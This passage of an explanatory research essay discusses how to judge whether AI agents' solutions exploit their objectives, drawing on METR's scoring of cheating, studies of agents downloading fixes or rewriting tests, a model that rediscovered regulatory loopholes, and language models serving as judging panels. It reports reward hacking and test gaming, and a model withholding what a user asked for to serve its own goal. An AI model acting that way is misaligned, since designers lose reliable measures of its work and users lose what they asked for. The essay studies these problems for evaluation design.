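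Ludwig and colleagues plan to publish the records of these runs. Another team could show some of them to the creators of the tasks, to software engineers who had no part in the research, to lawyers and to laypeople. It should give them the agent's original instructions, without the statement that the agent had to work alone, and ask whether the agent complied. It could then state the creators' purpose and ask again. That would be close to the missing experiment, at least for one type of exploit.

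### How much the verdict can matter

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The higher estimate is a poor guide to the model's ability, because METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but the scoring choice still changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

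Ludwig and colleagues' results show the same problem on a more familiar scale. With the standard instructions and internet access, one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, resolved 89.6% of the tasks. In 72.1% of all runs, it did so after a successful exploit, and counting those runs as failures would reduce its score to 17.5%.

But 17.5% would be a bad estimate of the model's skill, because an agent that downloads a fix may have been able to write one. When the researchers added the originality rule, the same model resolved 76.9% of the tasks. So even a panel that identifies every exploit can't tell the designers how well the agent would have done without exploits. To learn that, the designers have to run the agent again under better instructions.

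### Later amendments as the rule-maker's verdict

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used changes to rules as a record of the exploits that rule-makers had rejected. They collected 32 sets of real rules, on subjects such as drug patents, airline tickets and share dealing, that had contained known loopholes. They restored the earlier wording and trained a language model to score as high as it could in a simulation of each set, without telling it to look for loopholes. They then compared its strategies with the later amendments.

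The model's strategies matched 61% of the amendments, and 91% of the strategies matched at least one amendment. For example, its plan for buying cheap airline tickets included booking a journey with a stop at the traveller's real destination and skipping the last flight. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, since airlines send checked bags to the final destination on the ticket.

An amendment can be good evidence of a considered verdict, because rule-makers usually amend a rule after learning what people have done under it, and often after a long debate. An amendment also has a date and a definite wording, unlike a designer's memory of what she meant.

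However, the drug-patent example shows how much the value of this evidence can vary. The trained model found versions of three strategies that makers of brand-name drugs have used to delay cheaper generics. First, a 1984 American law let them delay a generic for 30 months by going to court, and some obtained several delays in a row. In 2003 Congress limited them to one for each generic application. Second, companies have made payments to settle such disputes and delay a generic, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could violate competition law. Third, companies have moved patients to a slightly different version of a drug before a generic arrives. Bills to restrict this had still not passed in 2026.

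Only the 2003 limit came from Congress, the body that wrote the law, and it was a different Congress almost twenty years later. The 2013 ruling came from a court. The unpassed bills show very little about what Congress as a whole thinks, since a bill can fail because members approve of the practice, are deadlocked or were lobbied by a company. So the lack of an amendment doesn't mean that a rule-maker accepts an exploit.

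An amendment can also introduce a new purpose. A government may abolish a tax relief because it needs the money, even if everyone who claimed it used it as intended. And an amendment's wording can cover more than its drafters object to. Suppose the designers in the coding example first scored their agent only on passing tests, then forbade all edits to the tests folder after it rewrote a test. The new instruction would also forbid correcting a spelling mistake there, but that wouldn't mean they objected to such corrections.

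The records that Liu and colleagues used also contain only conduct that rule-makers rejected. They can show whether a panel recognises known exploits, but not how often it would condemn acceptable conduct. After near-duplicates were removed, about 13% of the trained model's strategies matched no amendment. Liu and colleagues count these as new discoveries, but the rule-makers might have accepted some of them.

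Another language model decided which strategies matched which amendments, and the researchers checked its decisions against human judgments. Two annotators judged 100 strategy-amendment pairs and agreed on 83. A third person settled the rest. The model matched the final human answer on 93 of the 100 pairs (kappa 0.86).

That is a good result, but the annotators judged whether a strategy used the loophole that an amendment closed. They didn't judge whether the strategy was an exploit, which the method assumes the amendment settled. The two questions can have different answers. In three of the model's seven errors, it reported a match although the strategy did what the amendment required. In one of these, the amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the strategy was to remove them.

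Amendments may be better evidence for AI objectives than for laws. A small team can change its instructions the day after it finds an exploit, while the same people are still there to explain why. Many teams also keep old versions of their tests and instructions. Researchers could show a panel an earlier version of an objective and a solution, hide what happened next, and ask whether the designers later prohibited that solution. They would also need to include solutions that the designers examined and allowed, because otherwise a panel could get a perfect score by answering that every solution was prohibited.

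### Language models as a panel

Researchers already use language models to judge exploits, mostly because people can't read thousands of long records. A designer who lets models interpret an objective as well as check facts needs to know how those models weigh the objective's text against its purpose.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on rules such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant. In one experiment, 115 people and four models judged either cases from Flanagan's earlier research or new ones written to match them. The new cases were written after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Text and purpose both influenced every model's answers, as they did people's. Both people and models gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers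 hadn't expected.

Four newer and smaller models also judged much as people did. Across different instructions and answer scales, the typical correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was about 0.78. But a high correlation shows only that a model ranks cases in much the same order as people do. A model that rated every case two points more leniently than people did could still correlate perfectly with them. And if laypeople are too lenient about exploits, a model whose ratings match theirs will be too lenient as well.

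Models with similar correlations can also give different verdicts. In another experiment, Nunes and colleagues told models to reflect for 15 seconds before answering, although this gave them no extra time. The table compares two of the models, both from 2024, with people in Flanagan and colleagues' research who did have to wait.

| Said the person broke the rule | Text-only violation | Purpose-only violation |
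|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 70% | 49% |

Claude was much stricter than people about harmless breaches of the text, while Gemini was almost twice as likely as people to object to acts that followed the text but defeated its purpose. A designer who replaced one model with the other could therefore change the panel's bias without meaning to.

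Nunes and colleagues adjusted the models' settings to match the variation among people, but repeated runs of one model still varied less than people did, as in Martínez's study. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for a case averaged 1.16 among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. If a company investigates every solution that a substantial minority objects to, but all the votes come from the same model, it may never see such a minority.

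More deliberation made people more textualist, but it doesn't necessarily have that effect on models. When Nunes and colleagues let five models from 2025 and 2026 reason more before answering, most showed no detectable change, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS gave the text somewhat less weight.

A model may be more useful if the designers ask it what they meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some gold rings". When asked separately whether the user wanted one ring or more than one, 11 of 14 models always answered correctly. But one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the user a single item in 318 of 480 trials with various objects.

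Llama's behaviour came from a goal that conflicted with what the user wanted, not from a failure to understand the user. A model on a panel has no such goal unless its designers give it one, for example by rewarding it when the company's agent scores well. But almost any reader can tell what "some" means in the request about gold rings. Working out why a software team protected a folder is harder, and understanding that request is weak evidence that a model could do it.

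Models are worse at recognising exploits of complicated rules. When Liu and colleagues asked their model whether the loopholes it had discovered were exploitative, it classified only 37% of them as exploitative on average. It did better when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, and often missed strategies that relied on ambiguous procedures or on how several institutions' rules interact. People who judge by their own morals might have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on a model to report its own exploits.

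Sympathy may affect models' decisions less than people's. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not, the reverse of the result with the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked. They concluded that it was more formalist than the human judges.

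Formalism in this sense doesn't always mean following the text against the purpose. The experiment didn't set the two against each other, and the models that He and colleagues tested without instructions tended to favour the presumed intention. A model that gives weight to precedent could help designers who have already ruled on similar solutions, as long as those rulings cover some exploits.
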